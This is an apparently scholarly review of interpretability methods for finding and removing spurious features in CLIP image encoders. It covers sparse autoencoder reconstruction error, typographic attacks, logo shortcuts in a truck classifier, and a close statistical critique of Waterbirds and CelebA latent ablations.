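| Layer 0 | 0.892 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.4% |
| Layer 1 | 0.817 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.4% |
| Layer 1, less sparse SAE | 0.907 | 3.413 | 3.895 | 16.308 | 96.3% |
| Layer 4 | 0.771 | 3.409 | 3.481 | 4.789 | 94.8% |

The SAE on layer 4 explains the least variance but also raises the loss the least, by 0.07. The sparser SAE on layer 1 explains more variance but raises the loss by 1.11, about fifteen times as much. Even the less sparse one on layer 1, which explains 90.7%, raises the loss several times as much as the one on layer 4. The results with the output zeroed suggest that this is because the encoder depends far more on the layer 1 MLP's output, so small errors there raise the loss a lot. Within layer 1, the loss falls steadily as explained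 variance rises. Explained variance can rank SAEs trained on the same activations, but it is a poor guide to how harmful an error is at a different layer.

"Loss recovered" is based on the output, but it can still understate the damage a reconstruction does. It divides the improvement over zeroing the layer by the largest improvement possible. The sparser layer 1 SAE scores slightly higher than the layer 0 SAE, although it adds twelve times as much to the loss. This happens because zeroing layer 1 is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

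Their figures for the SAEs that keep the 64 largest activations have a different problem, which is that the loss is too insensitive to establish that these SAEs are harmless. The SAEs apply to the residual stream, the running vector that every layer adds to, which is also where the Waterbirds and CelebA ablations take place. They leave between 17% and 32% of the variance unexplained, yet the loss is 6.762 at every layer both with and without the reconstruction. Zeroing the vector raises the loss only to 6.908, which is log(1,000), the loss from guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes. By this measure, the intact model is barely better than guessing. That would happen if the calculation left out CLIP's temperature constant, which makes the probabilities much sharper. The ablations themselves probably kept the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, since zeroing random latents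 usually left Waterbirds accuracy exactly unchanged.

Reconstruction quality is also only weakly related to whether latents' effects combine predictably. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in a small language model. Across three tasks, the correlation between unexplained variance and mistakes about the direction of the latents' joint effect ranged from −0.11 to −0.01. For a measure based on the latents' actual effects, the correlation with these mistakes was 0.27 to 0.43.

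### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the error ε is far from random in three language models. If it were random noise, it would rarely contain much of any one feature, and the duck's missing 1.1 units of background would be an unlikely accident. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector from the original activation. On new text, it explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and about half in typical cases. A linear prediction of the error's squared length usually explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that squared length.

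Shrinkage alone does not explain why an SAE's error can be predicted from its input. SAEs do tend to return vectors that are slightly too short (about 10% in some of these), and the missing length is easy to predict. But if that were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine close to 1, and Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5. They interpret the predictable error as a sign that the SAEs consistently fail to learn some large linear subspaces. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not recover what is missing from the reconstruction of a particular input.

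The unpredictable part of the error seems to be a different kind of error from the predictable part. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity. New SAEs trained on it also found latents that were less interpretable than those found by SAEs trained on the predictable part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is safe to discard.

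These results are about text, and CLIP's errors may have a different makeup. The check is easy to adapt by training a linear classifier to tell land from water using only ε. If the classifier succeeds, the SAE has left background information in the error, and a null result from ablating the background latents with the error kept would be weak evidence that CLIP ignores the background. If it fails, the false negative in the duck example becomes much less likely, at least for background that a linear classifier can detect.

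### Massive activations

High explained variance can also hide a large error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study models in which a few tokens have enormous values in a few coordinates, so most of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well will score well even if it reconstructs everything else badly. If the direction holds a share s of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for everything else is about 1/(1 − s) times the reported FVU. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

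Delisle and Tan tested one vision transformer, DINOv2-base, which learns from images without captions, and did not test CLIP. In DINOv2's patch tokens, the leading direction held 96.2% of the variance. The SAE's reported FVU was 0.013 overall, but outside that direction it was 0.343, about 26 times higher. For a version of DINOv2 with registers (extra tokens in which the network can store intermediate results), the two values were nearly equal, at 0.428 overall and 0.441 outside the leading direction. Judged by overall FVU, the SAE for the version with registers looks much worse, but outside the leading direction the two SAEs have fairly close FVUs.

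*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found that CLIP also has unusually large patch tokens. They appeared in three versions of its encoder, and their positions changed when the image crop shifted by a single patch. Earlier work reviewed in the paper found such tokens mostly in uninformative patches, such as plain backgrounds, where they store information about the whole image. These large tokens could inflate explained variance on CLIP's patch tokens too. The amount of inflation would depend on the share of variance along the leading direction, which ranged from 70% to 99.9% in the language models Delisle and Tan studied.

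Massive activations also distort ablations, and the remedies above don't fix it. An SAE can build one strong direction out of several latents that each point slightly away from it, as long as their sideways parts cancel. Take a duck on a blank background, with embedding (2, 0), and an SAE that writes it as

1.25 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1.25 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 0)

The reconstruction is perfect, so keeping or dropping the error makes no difference. Zeroing the latent with direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves (1, 0.75), so the ablation creates 0.75 units of land background that the photograph never contained. The scores become 1.0 for waterbird and 1.2 for landbird, which flips the prediction.

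Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in language models, using the intact reconstruction as their baseline. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to the leading direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole latent. Training the SAE on activations without the leading direction, then adding that direction back, made the top latents much more reproducible. The same change did little for DINOv2, where the FVU outside the direction fell only from 0.343 to 0.333 and the share of all latents that recurred between training runs dropped from 29% to 17%.

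### Training sparsity into the encoder

Another approach is to train an encoder whose embedding is already sparse, so there is nothing to reconstruct. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) modify ordinary CLIP training by setting negative values in the final embedding to zero and expanding the embedding from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. In the main model, fewer than 1% of the coordinates are active for a typical image.

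Each coordinate of the image embedding u then serves as a latent. Before the embeddings are divided by their lengths, coordinate j contributes exactly uⱼ (w₁ⱼ − w₂ⱼ) to class 1's lead over class 2, where w₁ and w₂ are the text embeddings. Zeroing uⱼ removes only that contribution, and there is no reconstruction error ε to keep or drop.

The sparse model is about as accurate as a dense model trained on the same data. It averaged 75.6% on six general zero-shot benchmarks, compared with 75.1% for the dense model, and 81.0% on six fine-grained ones, compared with 80.4%, but it was 0.9 points worse on ImageNet. Qin and colleagues also tested an SAE from *Prisma* on a smaller, ordinary CLIP model. Replacing the model's original vectors with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the general average by 0.9 points and the fine-grained average by 1.6 points.

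The sparse model was worse at matching images with captions. Given a caption, it ranked the right image first 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the dense model. Qin and colleagues suspect this is because it concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several. If so, it may also rely less on backgrounds than ordinary CLIP does, and an ablation in Sparse CLIP would not show what the original encoder uses. The method also makes only the final embedding sparse, so studying how an earlier layer passes background information to that embedding would still require an SAE or something similar, which would introduce reconstruction error.

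## Written text, logos and watermarks in the image

Written text is the spurious feature in CLIP whose effect is easiest to demonstrate, because anyone can write a word on a picture and see whether the prediction changes. Goh (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found neurons in the encoder that respond both to a thing and to its written name, such as one that responds to images of Spider-Man and to the word "spider". OpenAI described another that responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, and showed that triggering it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. OpenAI named these manipulations typographic attacks.

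To find out which part of the encoder is responsible, researchers switch off a suspected part while the word is still in the picture.

### Zeroing 495 text latents

Joseph and colleagues did this with SAE latents. They made a copy of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a misleading word on every image. They selected the latents whose average activation was at least 1 higher on this copy than on the original. To catch text latents the rule missed, they added every latent whose direction had a cosine above 0.2 with that of a selected one. They then zeroed all 495 latents together, about 1% of the 49,152 in the last layer.

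They then ran zero-shot classification on three benchmarks, which differ a lot in size. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes all three as photographs with a misleading word on a sticky note. The table gives the accuracy in identifying the real object.

| Defence | RTA-100 (1,000 images) | PAINT (110 images) | Disentangling (180 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
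| Learned text prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| 495 latents zeroed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Prefix and zeroed latents | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Zeroing the latents corrected a net total of about 60 photographs in RTA-100 and 45 in Disentangling, but only about four in PAINT. Joseph and colleagues present the PAINT result as beating the state of the art, but zeroing the latents got only roughly one more photograph right there than the prefix did. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, so either the encoder makes some use of text in ordinary photographs, or some of the 495 latents also carry other information.

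Joseph and colleagues report no random-latent control for this test. Random damage is unlikely to raise accuracy by 25 points, so the missing control does little to weaken the conclusion that these latents jointly affect the output. It is much less clear how many of the 495 are responsible. A latent could enter the set with a cosine of 0.2 to a text latent, which is an angle of about 78 degrees and so nearly perpendicular. Joseph and colleagues also tuned both thresholds on validation data. A few dozen latents might produce most of the gain, and identifying them would take something like the attribution method Dreyer and colleagues used to find typographic failures.

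The learned prefix in the table comes from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023). It is a trained token placed before the class name in the prompt. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the prefix changes the class vectors but not the image embedding. The prefix alone raised accuracy on Disentangling from 54% to 83%, so a text latent that causes errors with one set of prompts may be nearly harmless with another. Combining the two defences added another five points, which suggests that each removes some influence of the text that the other leaves.

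### The attention heads that carry text

Information about text can also be blocked before it reaches the class token. In each layer, the class token collects information from the patches through several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every token and adds the weighted sum of the tokens' contents to the class token. Hufe and colleagues looked for heads that put most of their weight on patches with text.

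They first trained linear probes to identify the written word from the class token at each layer. In all five CLIP models they tested, from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, the probe's accuracy was low in early layers, rose abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the end. Accuracy on the pictured object rose gradually. The abrupt rise in word accuracy came only after layers that contained text-focused heads.

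To score a head, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of the class token's attention to patches fell on the text:

score = Σ over images of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches)

They then went down the ranking, zeroing each head's contribution to the class token, and kept a head off if this improved accuracy on attacked images. The search ended when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. It selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B.

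Switching off those eight raised ViT-B's accuracy from 56.3% to 68.3% on RTA-100, from 58.2% to 72.7% on PAINT and from 53.9% to 85.0% on Disentangling. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images rose from 74.4% to 75.0%. These gains are larger than those from zeroing the 495 latents, but the two experiments used different CLIP models. Joseph and colleagues' model already scored 66% on RTA-100 with no defence, about ten points higher than this one did.

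Hufe and colleagues compared their method, switching off attention heads, with the learned prefix on a single model, ViT-L. Their method did better on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% against 71.8%), but much worse on Disentangling (60.6% against 82.8%).

They also compared switching off the selected heads with blurring the text that a detector found in attacked ImageNet-100 images. This gives a rough estimate of how much of the text's effect passes through those heads. For ViT-B, blurring raised accuracy from 46.9% to 68.5%, while switching off the heads raised it to 66.8%, which is 92% of the improvement from blurring. For the other four models, the share is between 67% and 88%. Blurring is an imperfect reference, since the detector can miss a word and the blur can hide part of the object, but most of the effect does seem to pass through a small set of heads.

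Two further results support the view that these heads carry information about text. Turning them off cut ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition benchmark from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues also left the heads on and gradually shifted their attention from the patches to the class token, which steadily weakened the attacks. Shifting attention the other way made the attacks stronger.

WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for photographs of skin lesions, has the same vulnerability. Adding misleading words to the photographs lowered its zero-shot accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off text heads raised it to 81.4%. On HAM10k, another lesion dataset, switching off the heads also raised accuracy on the unaltered photographs, from 35.7% to 40.2%. Incidental markings in those photographs might have been misleading the model, but Hufe and colleagues did not test this,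 and the heads may also carry information other than text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found text heads without searching for the ones that improve accuracy. They drew many random directions u in each head's output space. For each direction, they calculated how much the head's output along u would change if the class token attended slightly more to a given patch:

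A (V − F)

Here A is the attention the head gives the patch, V is the amount of u in what the patch contributes, and F is the amount of u in the head's whole output. A patch scores highly if the head attends to it and its contribution contains more of u than the head's whole output does. The heads to suppress were those whose high scores fell mostly on text patches, compared with other heads in the same layer.

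Averaged over five CLIP models, this gave an accuracy of 71.7% on RTA-100, 74.7% on PAINT and 78.7% on Disentangling. Hufe and colleagues' search, run on the same small amount of data, gave 67.0%, 70.1% and 67.6%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images was almost equal, at 81.0% and 81.3%.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often CLIP chose the written word, which measures the text's influence more directly than accuracy on the object does. ViT-H chose it on 42.0% of RTA-100 images before any heads were suppressed. Suppressing four heads reduced this to 27.1%, and suppressing 15 reduced it to 15.4%. Suppressing 24 reduced it only to 14.0%, so some of the text's influence probably reaches the prediction through other parts of the model.

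Neither method for finding heads needs an SAE, and Liu and colleagues use random directions. So although the 495-latent experiment is good evidence that CLIP's predictions depend on text features, it is weak evidence that a learned dictionary is needed to find or remove them. A dictionary could still help make finer distinctions, because a single head may respond to the text on price tags, street signs and copyright lines alike.

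### A logo in a truck classifier

The words in typographic attacks name a competing class, so the text encoder already links them to a wrong answer. A logo usually names none of the classes, but a linear probe can still learn to rely on it, as with the stock agency's watermark in the earlier example. Kauffmann and colleagues found a real case of this. The figures below are from their 2024 preprint. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published a revised version as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

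They studied a version of CLIP whose encoder is a convolutional network, ResNet-50, instead of a vision transformer. To see why it represents two images as similar, they used a method called BiLRP. The similarity is the dot product of the two embeddings, a sum with one term per coordinate. BiLRP traces each coordinate back through the network and divides its value among the patches of each image. If rₖ(p) is the share of coordinate k that comes from patch p of one image, and r′ₖ(q) the share from patch q of the other, then the pair of patches contributes

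R(p, q) = Σₖ rₖ(p) r′ₖ(q)

Much of the similarity between CLIP's representations of two garbage truck photographs came from a logo in the lower left corner of both. In SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two networks trained on images without captions, the similarity came from the trucks instead.

Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear probes to distinguish eight kinds of truck, and tested them on 400 images before and after inserting a similar logo into every one. The CLIP probe's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, which is 18 fewer correct images. Probes on SimCLR, Barlow Twins and an ordinary supervised network lost less than one percentage point. The logo pushed the CLIP probe's predictions towards garbage trucks, the class it had accompanied in training. With the logo present, 55.1% of that probe's errors were images wrongly called garbage trucks, compared with under 15% for the other networks.

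To remove the influence of text, they deleted feature maps from an early layer of the encoder. A feature map is one channel of a convolutional network, which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. They deleted the maps that responded most to text:

| Feature maps removed | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, logo on every image | Loss from the logo |
|---|---|---|---|
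| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% | 1.2 points |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% | 0.2 points |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 0 |

Removing one map eliminated nearly three quarters of the loss, and removing ten eliminated all of it without hurting performance on the original images. Removing twenty also destroyed information about trucks. The table has no control that removes random maps, but general damage would probably not close the gap between the two columns while leaving the first one unchanged.

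Kauffmann and colleagues describe the probes as built on each modified encoder, which suggests that they trained a new probe after every deletion. If so, the table shows that a probe can no longer learn to use the logo once these maps are gone. It would be weaker evidence that the original probe relied on these particular maps, because the new probe could have compensated by giving more weight to the trucks. The table also suggests that CLIP never needed the logo to reach 85%, although they attribute part of that accuracy to the logo.

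They also found that CLIP matched photographs of people holding fish by the people's faces. This did little apparent harm to accuracy. A probe for 16 kinds of fish scored 83.8% on images with people, after reweighting to balance the classes, and 82.5% on images without them. They did not try removing face features.

### Annotations on chest X-rays

Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example has higher stakes but less causal evidence. They trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 from the embeddings of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captioned radiology images. All the positive scans and some of the negative ones came from a newer collection on GitHub, and the other negatives came from an older archive from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

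| Test scans | Accuracy, averaged over classes | False positives among negative scans |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 88.6% | 14% |
| NIH only | 100% | 0% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The 40% is 10 of the 25 negative scans from GitHub. A hospital that looked only at the overall accuracy would miss this problem. Scans from a real mix of patients would probably resemble the GitHub scans more than the uniform NIH ones.

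Using BiLRP, Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between positive scans to printed annotations instead of the lungs. The same kind of analysis of the classifier showed that annotations in the upper right corner, which NIH scans have in a consistent style, counted as evidence against COVID-19. They conclude that the GitHub negatives became false positives because their annotations look different.

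That is plausible, but they didn't remove the text-responsive features from PubMedCLIP or erase the annotations from the scans. The NIH scans are all negative and come from a single hospital, while the GitHub scans come from many places. Any visible difference between the two sources would therefore help the classifier during training and could produce the same false positives. The truck experiment is therefore stronger evidence.

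### Watermarks that were already there

None of these experiments involved zeroing an SAE latent for real watermarks. The truck experiment comes closest, because Kauffmann and colleagues also describe the logo as a copyright tag. However, they removed feature maps instead of latents and measured the effect with logos they had inserted themselves.

Hufe and colleagues found that the ViT-B head with the highest text score attends strongly to patches of some ordinary ImageNet-100 images. On inspection, these contained incidental text that was already in the photographs, such as watermarks and copyright tags. Information about a real watermark can therefore reach the class token, but this doesn't establish that it changes any predictions. Hufe and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for watermarked images, and the nearly unchanged accuracy on ImageNet-100 as a whole could hide an effect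 on a small number of watermarked images.

Inserting a watermark into an image tests whether the classifier depends on the watermark. The insertion may activate latents for lettering, logos and pale diagonal lines, suppress latents for whatever the watermark covers, and change the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A change in the prediction therefore doesn't show how much of the change, if any, is due to a latent named "watermark".

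Inserting the watermark with and without ablating its latent would separate these possibilities. Suppose that inserting a watermark raises the garbage-truck class's lead over its nearest rival by 1.0, but by only 0.7 when the watermark latent is held at zero in both versions of the image. The latent then accounts for 0.3 of the increase, and the other 0.7 doesn't depend on it. The last column of the truck table makes a similar comparison for feature maps, but measures accuracy instead of the lead.

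Photographs that already contain watermarks usually have no clean copy for comparison, so an experimenter would have to zero the latent on these photographs and compare the resulting change with the change from zeroing other latents of similar activity. The effect would be easiest to find in a probe trained on data where the watermark appeared mostly in one class, as with the garbage trucks.

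## Hair colour and bird backgrounds in zero-shot CLIP

Joseph and colleagues also ablated SAE latents for two attributes already in the photographs, blond hair in CelebA and the background in Waterbirds. They edited one layer of CLIP ViT-B/32 at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy, using the task of telling men from women on CelebA. The best ablation raised worst-group accuracy from 77.78% to 86.67% on CelebA and from 22.43% to 36.6% on Waterbirds. Under a stricter rule for choosing the latents, the best ablation reached only 81.11% on CelebA and 24.61% on Waterbirds.

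### Choosing the latents

Joseph and colleagues compared training images with and without the attribute, as they did for written text. In each layer, they selected every latent j that satisfied

mean of aⱼ with the attribute > mean of aⱼ without it + τ

They then zeroed the whole set at once. A high threshold τ selects a few latents strongly linked to the attribute, while a low one also includes latents with almost no link to it.

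They tried values of τ from 0.000001 to 1 on validation images and kept two for each layer, one chosen by a strict criterion and one by a relaxed criterion. The strict criterion maximizes both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed criterion prioritizes worst-group accuracy and allows a drop of up to 4% in the other groups' accuracy. They then measured accuracy on separate test images.

They repeated this with SAEs that penalize the sum of the activations ("vanilla") and SAEs that keep only the k largest (Top-K). Some were trained on ImageNet and others on the benchmark itself. They used five dictionaries for CelebA and three for Waterbirds, each covering 12 layers (0 to 11). Two CelebA results are missing, so each criterion has 58 runs on CelebA and 36 on Waterbirds.

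### How many images changed

The worst groups are small. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *SAGE* (2026) both list 180 blond men in the CelebA test set and 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set. The reported percentages match these sizes, since 77.78% is 140 of 180 and 22.43% is 144 of 642. The worst Waterbirds group can't be landbirds, because each landbird group has 2,255 images and no whole number of images out of 2,255 rounds to 22.43%.

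The table converts the results to images. The "average" column covers every dictionary and layer, including those that did nothing.

| Benchmark and criterion | Correct before ablation | Best SAE run | Average SAE run | Best random-latent run | Best neuron run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strict | 140 of 180 | +6 | +2.0 | 0 | +2 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 140 of 180 | +16 | +5.3 | +2 | +5 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 144 of 642 | +14 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 |
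| Waterbirds, relaxed | 144 of 642 | +91 | +12.6 | +1 | 0 |

The overall accuracies on CelebA are all multiples of 1/720, so Joseph and colleagues probably tested 180 images from each of the four groups instead of all 19,962 images. Unmodified CLIP made 52 errors on those 720 images, 40 of them in the worst group. The best relaxed ablation reduced the errors in that group from 40 to 24 and raised the total in the other three from 12 to 14.

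The overall Waterbirds accuracy of 68.81% is consistent with an unweighted count of 3,987 correct images out of 5,794. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the rare groups very little weight, so averages computed that way are not comparable with this one.

The probability of getting these gains by luck depends on how many predictions changed in each direction, but the paper gives only totals. Suppose an ablation is as likely to worsen each prediction it changes as to improve it. If it changed exactly six predictions in the worst CelebA group, the probability that all six improved would be 1/64. If it changed ten, the probability of a net gain of at least six would be 5.5%. The strict CelebA gain is therefore weak evidence on its own.

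The relaxed Waterbirds gain is much too large to be this kind of luck. Even in the worst case, where the ablation broke all 144 correct predictions and fixed 235 others, the net gain of 91 would be more than four standard deviations from zero. In the same worst case, the relaxed CelebA gain would be two standard deviations from zero, and both strict gains would be less than one.

### The best of several dictionaries

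In their main results, Joseph and colleagues show only the best SAE for each layer, which they chose using the same test results they report. This biases the estimated gain upwards. Suppose five dictionaries each changed ten predictions independently and at random, so that the expected gain of each was zero. The best of the five would still classify between three and four more images correctly, on average. Choosing the best layer adds to the bias.

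For two layers on Waterbirds, the main results also combine figures from different dictionaries. The row for layer 2 lists an overall accuracy of 71.95% and a worst-group accuracy of 24.61%, but no single ablation achieved both. The first figure comes from the Top-K run described earlier, which lowered worst-group accuracy. The second comes from the vanilla SAE run, which had an overall accuracy of only 68.99%.

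This problem has fairly little effect on the strict CelebA result. In layer 7, the five dictionaries gained 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6 images, so choosing the best one added less than one image to the average. Of all 58 strict runs, 40 improved the worst group, 18 left it unchanged and none made it worse. These runs share the same 180 images, so they aren't independent, but noise alone would have produced some losses.

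The relaxed CelebA figure of 86.67% is more fragile. It comes from layer 9, where the four available dictionaries gained 16, 3, 6 and 15 images. The average gain over layers 7 to 9, about 10 images or 5.6 percentage points, is a better estimate of what a new dictionary would achieve in those layers.

On Waterbirds, the strict runs show almost no evidence of improvement. In 29 of the 36 runs, neither overall nor worst-group accuracy changed. The largest gain and the largest loss in the worst group were both 14 correctly classified images. The validation set has only 133 waterbirds on land, so a threshold can easily work well there and fail on the test set. Under the relaxed criterion, one ablation with a Waterbirds-trained SAE lost 21 correctly classified images in the group it was supposed to help.

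### What the controls rule out

Ablating random latents had almost no effect. The number of correctly classified images in the worst CelebA group never changed under the strict criterion and changed by between −1 and +2 under the relaxed one.

Most of those latents were probably inactive. A Top-K SAE with k = 64 activates one latent in 768 for each token, so 100 random latents would include an active one on only about one token in eight. The selection rule tends to pick latents that are often or strongly active on images with the attribute. The random runs therefore show that inserting the SAE and zeroing some of its entries doesn't alone raise accuracy, but they don't test the effect of removing an equal amount of unrelated activation.

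General damage is still an unlikely explanation for the largest gains. More random predictions could help waterbirds on land, where CLIP's accuracy is 22% in a two-class task, but they would also hurt the groups that CLIP mostly classifies correctly. The ablation that gained 91 correct predictions in the worst group lost a net 18 among the other 5,152 images.

A general bias towards one class is harder to rule out. Adding a constant to every image's "waterbird" score would correct some waterbirds on land without using any information about the background. It would also correct some waterbirds on water and misclassify some landbirds, and these changes could nearly cancel in the overall accuracy. On CelebA, a constant added to the "male" score could help blond men in the same way. The accuracy of every group would help show whether this happened, but Joseph and colleagues don't report it. Tuning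 such a constant on the validation images and comparing its gains with the ablation's would be a direct control.

Ablating neurons gained at most two images on CelebA under the strict criterion. Under the relaxed criterion, it raised worst-group accuracy to 80.56% in layer 1, a gain of five images, and gained three or four images in four other layers. Choosing the best run favours the SAEs, because they had up to five runs per layer and the neurons had one. A fairer comparison uses only the vanilla SAE and averages over all layers. Under the relaxed criterion, the average gain was 7.0 images from ablating latents and 1.6 from ablating neurons.

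On Waterbirds, neuron ablation left both accuracies exactly unchanged in every layer under both criteria. Zeroing even a few coordinates for every image would probably have changed an accuracy somewhere, so the search may have selected no neurons. The rule also suits neurons poorly because it selects only those with higher values when the attribute is present, and a neuron can also encode an attribute through lower values. The result therefore shows that this rule failed to find useful neurons, but it does not show that neurons cannot separate the background.

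### Whether the reconstruction error stayed in

Joseph and colleagues include an error term in their definition of the SAE but don't say whether they added it back when they ablated latents. The random runs suggest that they did.

The clearest case is the general Top-K SAE on Waterbirds under the relaxed criterion. In layer 1, zeroing the selected latents raised worst-group accuracy to 30.84%, so the selected set was not empty. Zeroing random latents left overall accuracy unchanged at 68.81% and worst-group accuracy unchanged at 22.43%. The SAE's reconstruction misses 17% of the variance in that layer, so substituting it for the original vectors would almost certainly have changed how many of the 5,794 images were classified correctly. The same pattern appears in layers 4, 6 and 11, where the SAEs miss 20% to 22% of the variance.

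If the error was kept, the large gains came from zeroing latents, but the small gains are ambiguous in the same way as the duck example with the error kept.

### Background latents or bird latents

The selection rule compares images with and without an attribute, but in these training sets the two groups also differ in class. Based on the group sizes in *Mind the GAP*, waterbirds make up 85% of the training images with a water background and under 2% of those with a land background. A latent for webbed feet or a gull's head would therefore be more active on images with a water background, and the rule could select it as easily as a latent for waves. Zeroing such a bird latent would remove evidence that the classifier should use.

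CelebA has the same problem. In its full training set, 94% of blond people are women, compared with 52% of everyone else. The rule can therefore select latents for lipstick or other features that distinguish women from men. Zeroing those could make CLIP classify more blond men correctly even if it ignored hair colour. Joseph and colleagues show images of blond hair for their CelebA latents, but a few examples can't establish what the whole set represents. Comparing blond and non-blond images separately among men and among women, and keeping only latents that differ in both comparisons, would remove most of this confusion. Their CelebA test set is balanced, and they may have balanced the training images too, which would also have reduced the confusion.

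The direction of the comparison also matters for Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues define the spurious attribute as a water background, so their rule selects latents that are more active over water. But the worst group is almost certainly waterbirds on land, where water latents should mostly be inactive. In the earlier example of the duck in a forest, the land latent caused the mistake, and zeroing a water latent would have changed nothing. If applied literally, the rule could therefore miss most of the background's effect on this group, however much CLIP relied on it. The paper also shows example latents for land backgrounds, so the ablations may have included both land and water latents.

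On CelebA, the attribute does match the worst group, blond men, because latents for blond hair are active on them. This may partly explain why the strict gains were more consistent there.

### Early layers for backgrounds, later layers for hair

Joseph and colleagues suggest that diffuse features such as land and water are easiest to separate in early layers, before they become entangled with other features, and that localized features such as blond hair may separate better in later layers. They base this on the best strict results, which came from layer 2 for Waterbirds and layers 7 and 8 for CelebA.

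For the relaxed results, this table shows the change in the number of worst-group images classified correctly, averaged over dictionaries for CelebA and listed separately for Waterbirds.

| Layer | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, vanilla | Waterbirds, general Top-K | Waterbirds, Top-K trained on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.6 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.4 | 0 | +54 | −21 |
| 2 | +6.5 | +14 | −5 | +8 |
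| 3 | +6.2 | +74 | 0 | −20 |
| 4 | +3.2 | +34 | +31 | 0 |
| 5 | +3.0 | +91 | +20 | 0 |
| 6 | +3.8 | +69 | +11 | +50 |
| 7 | +9.6 | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | +10.6 | +16 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +10.0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +4.0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | +3.2 | +9 | +1 | −8 |

The CelebA gains peak in layers 7 to 9, and the Waterbirds gains mostly come earlier. But the three Waterbirds dictionaries peak in layers 5, 1 and 6, so the best layer depends heavily on the dictionary. A zero in the table may mean that the search found no acceptable set of latents in that layer, rather than that the background was absent or entangled there.

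Two benchmarks are too few to show that the difference depends on whether a feature is diffuse or local. They also differ in their subjects, classes and baseline accuracy. A better test would keep the images and the task fixed and vary only the area that the spurious feature covers, for example by pasting forest behind the whole bird or into one corner.

### What a small effect implies

The best strict ablation corrected a net 14 of the 498 errors in the worst Waterbirds group, or 3%, and the best relaxed one corrected 18%. The background may have caused more of the errors than these ablations corrected, since Dai and Joshi's experiment with erased backgrounds showed that zero-shot CLIP uses them. The ablations could have missed much of that influence by selecting the wrong latents or leaving background information in the reconstruction error. The strict criterion also rejects any set of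 latents that helps the worst group at the expense of overall accuracy.

Some of the errors may also have little to do with the background. "Waterbird" is an unusual word for a gull or a puffin, and CLIP may match some of these birds poorly to the prompt against any background. After the best relaxed ablation, CLIP still misclassified 407 of the 642 images, which is worse than guessing.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) may have found a larger effect with ViSAE, a toolkit that traces how concepts pass through the layers of a vision transformer. They report that editing concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 48.2%. That is more than three times the best gain here if it means percentage points, but if it means a relative improvement, it is smaller than the 63% relative gain from 22.43% to 36.6%.

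The CelebA experiment gives better evidence that particular latents affect CLIP's output, because the gains recur across dictionaries in the same layers. But Joseph and colleagues did not report how many latents were in each set they zeroed, so the gain of 16 images can't be attributed to any single latent.

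## Ranking every latent by its estimated effect

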